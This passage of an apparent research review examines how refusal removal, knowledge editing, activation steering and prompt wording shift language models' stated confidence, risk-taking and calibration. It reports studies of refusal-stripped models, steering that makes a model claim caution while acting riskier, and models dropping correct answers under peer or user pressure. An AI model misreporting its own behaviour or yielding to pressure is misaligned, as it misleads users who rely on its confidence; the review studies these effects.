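The models were Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 30 billion. Each came in its original form and in a version from which the same outside developer had removed refusals. Every version made each decision five times, which gives 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. (Fafuła reran the edited Gemma after finding a software fault in its first run.)

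| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of calls for a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Change in mean stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 before, 2.73 after | 3.46 before, 1.29 after |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 before, 2.18 after | 1.29 before, 2.28 after |

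The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because calls made in the same week are not independent.

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals, but Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly while Qwen's rose. The edited Gemma also used fewer words of uncertainty, so its text and its confidence numbers could lead readers to different conclusions. Its decisions were no less stable than the original's, and repeated calls on the same evidence agreed 91–95% of the time in all four versions. The original Qwen chose a one-week horizon for about 95% of its calls, compared with about 55% for the edited version.

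#### Why an almost unpredictable task is useful

If share prices were easy to predict, a model that called more rises might simply be reading the evidence better. Over a single week they are close to a coin flip. Suppose a price rises with probability $b$ whatever the evidence says, and a model calls a rise on a share $u$ of occasions. Its expected hit rate is

$$H = ub + (1-u)(1-b) = (1-b) + u(2b-1)$$

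When $b$ is one half, the hit rate is one half for every value of $u$. In that case, a steady difference between two versions of a model given the same evidence is more likely to come from inclination than from skill.

When $b$ is above one half, optimism can be mistaken for skill because calling more rises raises the hit rate. At $b = 0.55$, increasing the share of rise calls by 12.2 percentage points adds 1.2 points to the hit rate, and at $b = 0.45$ it lowers it by the same amount. Fafuła found this pattern in the trading results. On the 20 largest companies, the edited Gemma's calls earned an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original model's results were close to zero in both. No version beat buying and holding the market.

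Both versions of Qwen gave almost all their calls more than 60% confidence. If their true hit rate was close to 50%, both were overconfident, and the edit shifted confidence by another 11 points. The 0.8-point fall in Gemma's confidence is statistically clear but too small to matter to users.

#### Objections and replies

The rising market, with the main index up 15.4% over the period, is not a convincing explanation for the gap between the original and edited versions. Both were tested on the same market, and the gap also appeared in falling weeks. For Gemma it was 13.8 points in rising weeks and 9.0 in falling ones, and for Qwen it was 5.9 and 10.3. In each family the edited version was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks.

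Another possible explanation is that the edit only stopped the models from withholding opinions. Fafuła replies that the original models never refused any of their 10,800 decisions, and that removing an inhibition should have raised confidence in both families, whereas Gemma's fell. Neither point rules the explanation out, because post-training could make a model's forecasts more cautious without ever causing a refusal, and Gemma's fall in confidence was tiny. The share of Gemma's calls at or below 60% confidence did rise from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

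The edits might also have damaged the models. Fafuła notes that every reply was in the required format and that the two versions of Qwen followed instructions equally well. These checks would catch a badly broken model, but they don't measure how well it reasons. Gemma also became vaguer after the edit. The share of its replies that named a concrete price or level at which it would change its answer fell from 95% to 85%.

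Eighteen weeks of data establish the difference in optimism, which appears nearly every week, but cannot rule out a change in skill. If all 60 share prices moved together, there would be only 18 independent tests, and any hit rate between about 27% and 73% would be compatible with guessing. Real share prices do not all move together, so the test is stronger than that, but it could easily miss a small gain or loss in skill. Fafuła makes no economic claim beyond this null result, but concludes that the edit "changes disposition, not skill", which is a stronger claim about skill than the data support.

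#### What the design leaves open

Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions. The first, that the edited models would be more optimistic, held. The second, that fewer of their decisions would have a confidence of 45% or less, failed because hardly any version ever gave a confidence that low. The third was that the edited models would express less doubt in words. The counts of uncertainty words are consistent with this, but Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run and so treats the result as exploratory. If the list includes concessions, the edited Gemma's score rises instead of falling.

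The larger gap is that each family has only one edited version, made by one developer. The narrow intervals describe variation between weeks, not between edits, so a second attempt at removing Gemma's refusals might raise its confidence. There is also no version with random weight changes of similar size, which would show whether the effect is specific to removing refusals or would follow from any comparable change.

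The experiment also tested only one role, in Polish, with one fixed prompt. Fafuła acknowledges that a general drift towards positive or agreeable answers would look the same as financial optimism. A drift towards the label for a rise would too. An up-or-down forecast doesn't measure risk appetite either, because neither answer is the safe option.

### A thousand edited facts and the judgement of evidence

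Random weight changes are a central control in the work of Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. Anand changed 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one batch or one fact after another, and then tested the model on 174 other facts that it had originally known with confidence. In each test the model read a passage that either agreed with its remembered answer or contradicted it. Some of the contradictions were genuine updates, some were false claims, and some were false claims that invoked an authority. For a question $q$ and passage $c$, Anand measured

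$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the remembered answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ the alternative. A positive value means that the model favours the alternative, and a value far from zero in either direction means that it decides firmly. After the gentlest kind of editing, the spread of these values on false claims fell by 36%, so the model treated different facts more alike.

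#### The risk-coverage curve

A smaller spread can cause harm when a system relies on the model's confidence to decide which questions to leave to a person, although the model may still be most confident where it is right. A risk-coverage curve shows how well confidence works for this purpose. It plots the error rate among the questions answered (the risk) against the share answered (the coverage), taking the most confident decisions first. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

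If a model makes four decisions and is least confident in the only wrong one, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and 25% as coverage grows, an average of 6%. If it is most confident in the wrong one, the risk is 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, an average of 52%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. Like AUROC, the AURC depends on the order of the confidences, not their size, but it also rises when there are more errors overall.

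| Version of the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random change, matched in size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Severe random damage | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

In these experiments, LoRA trained a small set of added weights on one fact at a time, while MEMIT calculated changes to existing weights for 100 facts at once. The gentle LoRA edits left the model's MMLU score unchanged but raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) twenty times as much as a random change of matched size. Error among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three times the rise in overall error.

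#### How damaged the model was

The identical MMLU scores do not show that the gentle edits left the model otherwise intact. Every score is a multiple of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions, too few to detect a change of one or two percentage points. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss on ordinary text, rose from 9.80 to 28.96, which means the model typically gave the actual next token about a third of the probability it had before.

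Anand therefore also compared the edits with random damage at five levels of severity. The most severe level produced a perplexity similar to that of the LoRA edits and raised AURC by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for the LoRA edits. Comparing models with similar perplexity thus reduces the twentyfold difference to a factor of 1.2. This makes the LoRA result less striking, although the two models are not equivalent, because the randomly damaged one had also lost 25 points on MMLU.

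MEMIT provides better evidence that editing has a specific effect. It raised perplexity only to 11.49 and lowered the MMLU score by about two points, yet it harmed the ranking of decisions more than the severe random damage did.

Another control trained the model on shuffled answers, giving each fact the answer meant for a different one. After 100 edits, this reproduced the whole loss of spread that Anand saw with a harsher LoRA setting, which suggests that training itself caused the loss. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled version was too damaged to be informative, so this control can't show whether the gentle LoRA result has the same cause.

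The edits preserved accuracy only on the MMLU exam questions, although Anand's title also claims that the harm comes without a loss of accuracy. When the model answered with the help of retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits. This was a stress test in which every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The ECE that Anand recorded as a general check didn't reveal the drop either, moving only from 0.296 to 0.299 under the LoRA edits.

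The direction of the change depended on the editing method. The median fact shifted by 8.47 log-odds units towards the remembered answer after the LoRA edits, but by 1.69 units towards the document after the MEMIT edits. The rise in AURC was nearly the same for both methods.

In a second model, Mistral-7B, the same 1,000 edits raised the AURC by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending on their order. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, but still scored 100% on the usual test of whether the edited facts had changed.

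### Underconfidence about the edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, examined models' confidence in edited facts. For example, they might edit a model to give Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship as Syrian, then ask about it in the original wording and in a paraphrase. They tested five base models and the post-trained version of each, and measured confidence as the token probability of the whole answer.

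Two of their methods change weights. ROME alters the layer that contributes most to the fact, and MEND uses small auxiliary networks to work out the change. The table shows some results for paraphrased questions from one of their two datasets. Average confidence can be calculated from their published figures by adding the signed gap to accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy: before, after ROME | Average confidence: before, after ROME | Gap before | Gap after ROME | Gap after MEND |
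|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18%, 53% | 15%, 43% | −3 | −10 | +7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 22%, 40% | 32%, 43% | +10 | +3 | +21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25%, 69% | 13%, 55% | −12 | −14 | +3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21%, 64% | 24%, 56% | +4 | −9 | +19 |
| Mistral-7B | 18%, 38% | 16%, 36% | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21%, 44% | 26%, 43% | +5 | −1 | +9 |

In Llama-3-8B, confidence rose from 13% to 55%, but accuracy rose slightly more, so "underconfidence" here does not mean that confidence fell. With ROME, the signed gap moved downwards in all ten models on this dataset, though by less than one point in Mistral-7B. The questions and answers were also not identical before and after the edit. Before it, a reply counted as right if it gave the true fact, and afterwards if it gave the new, false one.

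MEND instead raised the gap in eight of the ten models on the first dataset, but lowered it in all ten on the second. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that only successful edits cause underconfidence. MEND's edits often failed on the first dataset, where the edited models gave the new answer to at most 48% of the paraphrased questions.

They suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer becomes more probable than its rivals, so nothing raises its probability further to match the accuracy. That is plausible for ROME, but it fits less well with their third method, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights and still usually left the models underconfident. After a successful edit, the post-trained models were mostly less underconfident than the base models. Their averages look better because their original overconfidence offset part of the shift towards underconfidence.

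### Why the purpose of an edit does not predict its direction

Refusal removal shifted confidence in opposite directions in two model families. LoRA and MEMIT made the same model more stubborn and more credulous respectively, and MEND's effect reversed between two sets of facts. A rough calculation explains how this can happen. If $\Delta w$ is a small change to the weights and $g$ is the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to them, then the change in confidence is approximately

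$$\Delta c \approx g \cdot \Delta w = \|g\|\,\|\Delta w\|\cos\theta$$

The sign depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two directions. A developer who chooses $\Delta w$ to remove refusals or insert a fact does not control that angle, which can differ between models, methods and kinds of question. Fafuła proposes a similar explanation and suggests measuring how closely each model's refusal direction aligns with a direction for optimism or caution. Nobody has yet reported that measurement for these models.

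Optimism rose in both of Fafuła's model families, but if each family's direction were a matter of chance, the two would agree half the time. Showing that refusal removal generally raises optimism would require testing more families and edits by more developers.

### Steering towards risk

With activation steering, researchers choose the direction in advance. The size of the effect and any damage to competence still have to be measured.

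Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, derived a risk direction from a model's own choices. They repeatedly offered Gemma-2-9B two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble the model chose stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. If the model picks a new gamble $z'$ over the current one $z$ with probability

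$$A(z',z) = \frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}$$

then over many rounds each gamble appears in proportion to $\pi$, the strength of the model's preference for it. After 3,000 choices they had a map of these preferences. They then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its internal activity and used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted the map. That pattern became the steering direction.

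Adding the direction made the model choose the risky option more often in four test gambles, and subtracting it made the model choose that option less often. A direction built from lists of words about risk and safety hardly changed the choices. The first direction also changed how dangerous the model rated 150 everyday activities and what it wrote about them. When steered towards risk, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense".

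Zhu and colleagues showed that steering can control a model's risky choices, but they did not report whether it changed the model's accuracy or general ability. The map also mixes risk with return, since anyone would prefer a higher chance of $100. The direction may therefore partly represent how attractive a gamble is. The change in the danger ratings suggests that steering altered the model's beliefs about risk as well as its appetite for it. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best layer to steer using the same four gambles they used to report the effect, which probably inflated the result. The smaller Gemma-2-2B always chose the risky option, and steering could not change that.

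In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) did check competence. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each linked to a concept. Strengthening a risk-aversion feature in Gemma-2-9B gradually moved its choices from a risky investment to a safe one. They then offered the model two projects with equal risk but different values, where even a more cautious investor should choose the more valuable one. The model chose it at every steering strength they tested. This is good evidence that steering had not simply impaired the model's choices, although one easy comparison is little evidence of how it would handle harder financial problems.

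Another test used the model to classify company news as positive or negative and built an investment portfolio from the results. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment made the model label fewer items positive, and those items were followed by larger gains. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its volatility, rose from 4.24 to 4.51. The model may not have understood the news any better, since applying a stricter threshold to the same ranking would also leave only the most promising items.

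### Steering towards confidence

Steering a model to be more confident can greatly increase its errors even if its accuracy hardly changes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. They built their steering direction using only cases where the model had been right, by comparing those where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with those where it only barely preferred one.

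| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20 | 14 |
| Strongly towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50 | 43 |

Accuracy on the answered questions differed by only 5.5 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers tripled. The two versions score almost the same if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, but the confident version scores far worse if a wrong answer loses twice as much.

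Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining to the real answers. This breakdown is less informative than it sounds, because the model abstains when that option is the most probable, so lowering the probability of abstaining is almost the same as making the model abstain less often. The steering is still strong evidence that changing an advisor's internal activity can cause it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

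Steering changed models' stated confidence in a predictable direction, but the size of the change depended heavily on the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked three small base models how likely they were to solve a problem, without having them solve it. They built a steering direction for each model using mathematics problems and applied it to MMLU questions. Over the same range of steering strengths, average stated confidence went from 4% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 58% to 69% in Qwen2.5-7B.

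Because the models answered the questions in a separate run, this steering could not affect their accuracy. When Miao and Ungar steered models that stated a confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, accuracy fell more the further confidence was shifted. Confidence and accuracy therefore seem separate partly because they were measured in separate runs. Miao and Ungar also found that the internal directions for stated confidence and accuracy were almost perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too, so this result means that the two signals have little in common, but it isn't evidence of a special mechanism that separates them.

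They applied this by predicting from a model's internal activity how likely it was to be right on each question, then steering its stated confidence to that level. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 15–36%, depending on the model, to 3–11%. They averaged 50 confidence replies per question, so a single reply would be less reliable.

### When a model's account of itself and its choices diverge

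Risk steering can also change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models of seven or eight billion parameters in nine ways. They gave the models two personality questionnaires and two games, turning over cards and inflating a balloon, in which each further step could add to the winnings or lose them.

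Directions built from descriptions of adventurous people changed questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change behaviour more than random directions did in any of 40 tests. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. After an edit, a model's answers to a questionnaire like the one Wang and colleagues used may therefore change when its choices have not, or vice versa.

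Behavioural directions built from one game also kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so a direction that works on gambles, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, may not make an advisor bolder about investments or health. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed the questionnaire answers, and reversed the sign of one. In 69–89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks.

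## Experiments that change only the prompt

Changing the prompt leaves a model's weights, and so its stored knowledge, unchanged. Any resulting change in stated confidence can't come from knowledge gained or lost, which makes prompts a convenient way to study expressed confidence separately from knowledge. But a prompt can still change how well the model uses that knowledge. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that Claude models answered factual questions significantly less accurately when the user came across as skeptical, credulous or adversarial. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy under each prompt to tell whether confidence changed independently of it.

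### Rewording the request for confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probabilities. An instruction to make the reported number reflect those probabilities had no significant effect on stated confidence or the correlation.

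Neutral rewording affects stated confidence less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.986 for stability when the wording of the question prompt varied and 0.913 when the wording of the confidence request varied. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two equivalent requests on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. However, the correlation would be the same if one wording raised or lowered every score by the same amount.

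Asking for confidence before the answer can have a much larger effect. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o obscure factual questions from SimpleQA in groups of ten. One prompt asked it to answer them and estimate how many it had got right. Another asked only how many it could answer correctly, and the researchers collected the answers separately. Accuracy was 36% both times, but average confidence was 78% with the first prompt and 25% with the second. On easier questions, accuracy was 74% with both prompts, and confidence barely differed (78% and 75%).

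This may be related to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own, since here the model has not yet written an answer. The method can also overcorrect. Llama-3-70B was right on 90% of college biology questions whether it gave its confidence with the answer or separately, but its ECE was 1.4% when it gave them together and 17.1% when it gave them separately. Xu and colleagues warn that separating the two can cause underconfidence on easy questions.

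### Experts and laypeople

Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet to play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Low confidence is arguably the right way to play a layman, and the role-play fails because the answers don't get worse. Either way, stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

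Llama and Claude were also less confident when playing women than when playing men, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o was about equally confident in both roles. The paper's account of race is inconsistent. Its introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among those that made models underconfident.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made replies longer, less direct and often more cautious, with extra caveats and specialist terms. It links the apparent gain in expertise more to style than to factual improvement. A model playing an expert might therefore state a higher confidence number while hedging more in its wording.

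### Prompts meant to improve forecasts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful test of confidence and accuracy together. The researchers gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended, using a plain prompt and 37 variations. They reported the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which measures boldness, and the change in Brier score.

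Bolder forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected Brier score is

$$E[B] = E[p(1-p)] = 0.25 - E[(p-0.5)^2]$$

Justified boldness should therefore lower the score. The third column below gives the expected reduction, calculated from the published means and standard deviations of the forecasts.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Brier change if calibrated | Brier change observed |
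|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 13.4 points | | |
| Superforecaster persona | 17.1 points | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | −0.017 | −0.011 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | −0.027 | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 points | −0.015 | +0.033 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | +0.002 | 0.000 |

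The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning produced the boldest forecasts and made them significantly less accurate. The superforecaster persona, which tells the model it is an exceptionally good forecaster, made forecasts almost four points bolder with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction to start from the base rate improved the score by about as much as the extra boldness would warrant, but this gain was not significant in the main analysis. The standard errors are about 0.005, so the small differences in the table are uncertain.

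The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect on either measure. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis, and one written by superforecasters made it worse. All these models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

Feedback may work better than instructions. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model answers practice questions, states its confidence and receives a score under a proper scoring rule. A short summary of its practice results then goes at the start of later prompts. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, this method had the best accuracy, ECE and Brier score of those compared, though another method had a slightly better AUROC. Unlike a general warning, a scored record contains information about how overconfident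 a particular model is.

### A sentence inserted into the model's reasoning

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let models reason about a question and then added one sentence at the end: "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could continue reasoning before it answered alone or called a tool, such as a web search. Both versions had the same question and earlier reasoning, so the inserted sentence explains the difference in tool use.

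Their measure of sensitivity is the difference in how often the model calls the tool:

$$S = P(\text{tool} \mid \text{doubt}) - P(\text{tool} \mid \text{confidence})$$

They measure targeting by whether the sentence changed the right decisions. A separate run without tools shows which questions each model can solve. A changed decision is well targeted if the model now answers alone on a question it solved in that run, or calls the tool on one it failed. The "lift" is the share of changes that are well targeted, minus the share expected if the same number of changes were made on random questions.

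The table gives both measures in percentage points for MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from supplied passages, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several implicit steps to answer.

| Model | MuSiQue: sensitivity | MuSiQue: lift | StrategyQA: sensitivity | StrategyQA: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | +18.8 | 22.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | +1.9 | 19.0 | +3.8 |
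| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | +5.2 | 33.9 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.3 | +6.8 | 38.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 24.2 | −7.9 | 7.3 | +5.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 66.5 | −0.4 | 25.8 | +0.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3 | −6.2 | 17.3 | +11.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 3.7 | −2.2 | 10.1 | +3.0 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 5.6 | −3.3 | 7.2 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.8 | +4.6 | 70.0 | −1.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 | +1.2 | 53.0 | −0.1 |

Doubt led to more tool use than confidence in all 22 tests, but the changes in tool use were only slightly better targeted than random ones. For the nine open-weight models (all but the last two rows), median sensitivity was 20.6 points and median lift was 2 points.

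The low lift of the most sensitive models is partly built into the measure. A model that always obeys the sentence changes every decision it can, so its lift is zero. The sentence was also unrelated to whether the answer was right, so a model could target its changes well only by choosing well when to ignore it. The models had some basis for choosing, because when no sentence was inserted, models in 17 of the 18 open-weight tests called the tool more often on questions they couldn't solve, though the median difference was only 5.6 points.

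A neutral sentence ("This is the answer I arrived at") usually had little effect, but it cut Qwen3-32B's tool use on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, so some of the effect may come from a cue that the reasoning is finished. Saxena and Upadhyay recorded only whether a model decided to call a tool and never ran the tools, so their results don't show whether final answers became more or less accurate.

### Instructions about which source to trust

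Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models a document that contradicted a known fact. In one condition, the model saw the document after it had already answered. In another, it had to answer only from the document, and in a third, it had to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

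In six of the eight, lower confidence correlated with following the false document (−0.16 to −0.23). In Claude Sonnet 4.6, with or without extended thinking, the correlation was close to zero. Claude often followed the document with high confidence even when the instructions favoured its own knowledge, so Jeripity Venkata concludes that its ratings reflected the framing of the instructions instead of its knowledge.

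Other figures in the paper fit this conclusion poorly. For obscure facts, Claude's correlation was −0.59 with the document-only condition left out but the own-knowledge condition still included. Claude's ratings also correlated more strongly with whether it had known the fact (about 0.39) than any other model's did (0.10 to 0.28). The document-only condition may be the simpler explanation, because ratings there express confidence in the document, as Jeripity Venkata notes. The study is better evidence that ratings given under different instructions aren't comparable than that Claude's confidence is unrelated to what it knows.

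### Answers that change while confidence does not

Social pressure can have the reverse effect, changing the answer but not the confidence. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, asked ten models about computer-generated images and recorded each answer with a confidence from 0 to 1. They then showed the model the same contradictory answer from three invented peers. That answer was correct whenever the model's own had been wrong, and incorrect otherwise. The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred in a control condition, where they only asked for a final answer.

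| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Mean confidence: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 84.4% | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| Inkling | 40.0% | 72.1% | 0.927 | 0.877 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 82.2% | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 78.5% | 0.950 | 0.957 |

The largest change in mean confidence across all models and conditions was 0.079, when Claude Sonnet 5 saw real answers from other models. These averages cover every question, so a fall in confidence on abandoned answers could offset a rise on corrected ones. Switching was also sometimes reasonable, since agreement among three peers would normally be some evidence for their answer. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna's mean confidence rose slightly while it gave up most of its correct answers, so a reader could not rely on its confidence to detect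 a reversal.

In a separate test, bare assertions from the user also made the models abandon correct answers (between 6% and 73% of them, after subtracting the control). Jawaid and colleagues report confidence only for the test with peers.

Falling confidence is sometimes a sign that a model will change its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) applied persuasion over several rounds. In the cases where a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell in each round before the change. Having to report their confidence also made models less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

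### Staking invented money

A model can also express confidence through a bet. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition the predictors only answered yes or no, and in the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency at even odds, from a starting balance of one million. Their predictions were correct 79.1% of the time without stakes and 81.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.089$).

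| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly better. The experiment doesn't show whether betting revealed confidence that the models already had or created it, because Todasco recorded no confidence in the condition without stakes. A third group that stated a probability for each prediction would have helped settle this.

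Large bets may look more accurate partly because they came later. A model could not stake more than its balance in a round, which limited the average stake to about 6,700 on each of the first round's 150 predictions. By the fourth round the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, which raised that limit to about 28,700. Accuracy in the staking condition rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds. Timing can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the largest bets were right 99% of the time, well above even the fourth round's 87%.

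Stakes also depend on both confidence and risk appetite. A stake $s$ on a prediction with probability $p$ of being right gains $s(2p-1)$ on average, so a risk-neutral bettor would put the maximum on the predictions it was most confident in until the money ran out. A more cautious bettor with the same beliefs would spread its money across more predictions.

Separating the two requires both stakes and stated probabilities for the same predictions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) has both for four AI agents that bet on the tournament's 104 matches. However, describing an action as a bet can itself change decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the prompt used this description. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

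### What an advisor's tone tells its user

The company that deploys an advisor usually gives it instructions that users never see. GPT-4o's average confidence on the same kind of question was 78% with one prompt and 25% with another, with identical accuracy, so users who don't know the prompt can infer little from how sure an advisor sounds. They can also infer little from how bold it is, since Wang and colleagues moved one model's risk score across most of the scale with cautious and aggressive prompts.

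Differences in confidence under a fixed prompt can still be informative, as the stakes in Todasco's experiment were. A user who has seen an advisor's past answers under the same instructions can learn how often it is right when it says "90%". That record may stop applying when the company rewrites the prompt, even if the model is the same.

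## AI forecasts scored against real events

Exam questions are a weak test of an AI advisor because their answers may be in the training data. A model can give a memorized answer correctly and confidently without weighing any evidence. Questions about events that happen after training ends avoid this problem, and they also resemble the questions people want advice on.

Scoring forecasts against real events is a strict test only if the model has no access to later information. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parametric leakage, where the training data contain the outcome, from feature leakage, where the outcome appears in material the model reads while forecasting, such as a web page edited after the supposed date of the forecast. Both can affect a backtest, which uses events that have already happened. A live test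 rules out both because it records the forecast before the outcome exists.

Scoring forecasts against real events also requires many questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is $0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$ per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

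### Questions from two prediction markets

KalshiBench, which Nel published in December 2025, has 300 questions from the American exchange Kalshi. More than 60% concerned sports, politics or entertainment. All were settled in October and November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the five models tested. The models saw only each question and the rules for settling it, and were right 64% to 69% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, because the answer to 40% of the 300 questions was "yes".

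Nel reports that all five models were overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of 40%, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24. The comparison with the constant forecast is unreliable for the other four. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those figures were probabilities of "yes", the answers they imply would have been right about 41% of the time. GPT-5.2's actual answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in that answer.

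The same check works for every model, using Nel's published counts and reading any figure above 50% as a "yes".

| Model | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy implied by the figures | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 66% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 46% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 0.339 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 51% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 0.347 |
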